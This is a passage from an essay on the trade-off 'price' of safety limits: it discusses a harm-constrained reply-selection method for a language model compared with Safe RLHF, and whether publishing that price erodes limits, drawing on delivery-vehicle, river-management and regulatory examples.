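A limit of −3 has a price of zero because the model already meets it. Each further step down the list looks about as demanding as the one before, but the price rises more than tenfold between −4.25 and −4.5. If the prices are accurate, tightening the limit from −3.75 to −4 loses at most 0.15 points of reward (after a deduction for straying from the original model), while tightening it from −4.25 to −4.5 loses between 0.4 and 4.3. Without the prices, someone might choose −4.5 because it sounds a little safer than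 −4.25.

The person still has to decide whether a point of harm is worth 0.61 points of reward or 1.66, and both kinds of point have meaning only within the two scoring models. Chittepu and colleagues didn't try to settle which rate is right. They set the limit at −4 for this model and 0.8 for another because this model already had low harm scores. A company could make the choice easier by showing people typical replies at each limit and asking which set they would be willing to publish.

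The procedure needs no further training of the language model, and changing the limit only means repeating the search on replies that already have scores. Using it takes more computation, because the model has to write 20 replies to every user's prompt. The study involved no decision makers and judged the results by the scores of separate reward and cost models. By those scores, the procedure balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods that left the language model unchanged, but retraining the model with Safe RLHF worked better still.

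### Whether showing the price weakens the limit

Some people would rather not see the price at all. Their objection to these procedures runs:

1. A limit restrains a company only while people treat it as settled.
2. A visible price gives them a reason to reopen it whenever loosening looks profitable.
3. The company receives the extra reward, and the people who may get hurt are seldom in the room.
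4. So a limit with a price attached will loosen over time.

The third premise is hard to dispute. A manager who hears every month that one more collision would allow 200 more deliveries may eventually accept the extra collision, and none of the procedures requires anyone to consult the residents.

The second premise is more doubtful. Miettinen and colleagues cite psychological research in which losses affect people more than equal gains. People who must give up one thing to get another may therefore stay close to where they started, or stop before finding the option they would like best. If so, a manager who starts from a budget of 3 may be reluctant to move in either direction, and the starting point could matter more than seeing the price.

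One method they describe, NAUTILUS, avoids this by starting from a point that is bad in every respect. For the delivery vehicle, that would be no deliveries and 8 collisions. The manager might then see 700 deliveries with 5.5 collisions, followed by 1,400 with 3. Each step improves both numbers, so the manager says which improvement matters more and never has to give up one for the other. But the method doesn't show how many deliveries the manager would have to give up to prevent one more collision, so the manager would have to examine the trade-offs around the final point separately.

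A low price can also be a reason to tighten a limit. At a budget of 3, avoiding another collision originally meant giving up 200 deliveries. With the careful mode from the previous section, a vehicle that can mix modes gives up only about 32. A manager who values avoiding a collision at 100 deliveries should now lower the budget to 1.5, but might never consider it without seeing the new price.

Sometimes the conflict is smaller than people feared. Shamir describes a dispute over the Cedar River, which supplies Seattle with water and is a spawning ground for fish. Once both sides accepted a model of fish production, the trade-off curve included a plan that was nearly the best possible for each. The curve also showed that no plan could support the number of spawning fish originally demanded, because the river didn't have enough water. In Shamir's account, a battle between interests "ended in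 cooperation". Many conflicts have no such solution, but the two sides would not have found this one if each had defended a fixed limit.

Hiding how many deliveries the safety budget prevents wouldn't stop the bargaining either. The company can see that number for itself, so secrecy would mainly keep the residents from checking its argument. Similarly, when the law barred the EPA from considering the cost of its ozone limits, the White House still considered it.

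It makes more sense to control who can change the limit, and when. The company could review its budget once a year, with residents present, and publish the old limit, the new one and the price of each. For a limit set by law, lawmakers should receive the price, and the company should have no power to act on it. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2024) teaches that the success of a trade-off analysis usually depends more on how people organise and run the process than on the technique. The cases here fit that view, although none of them compared people who saw the price with people who didn't.
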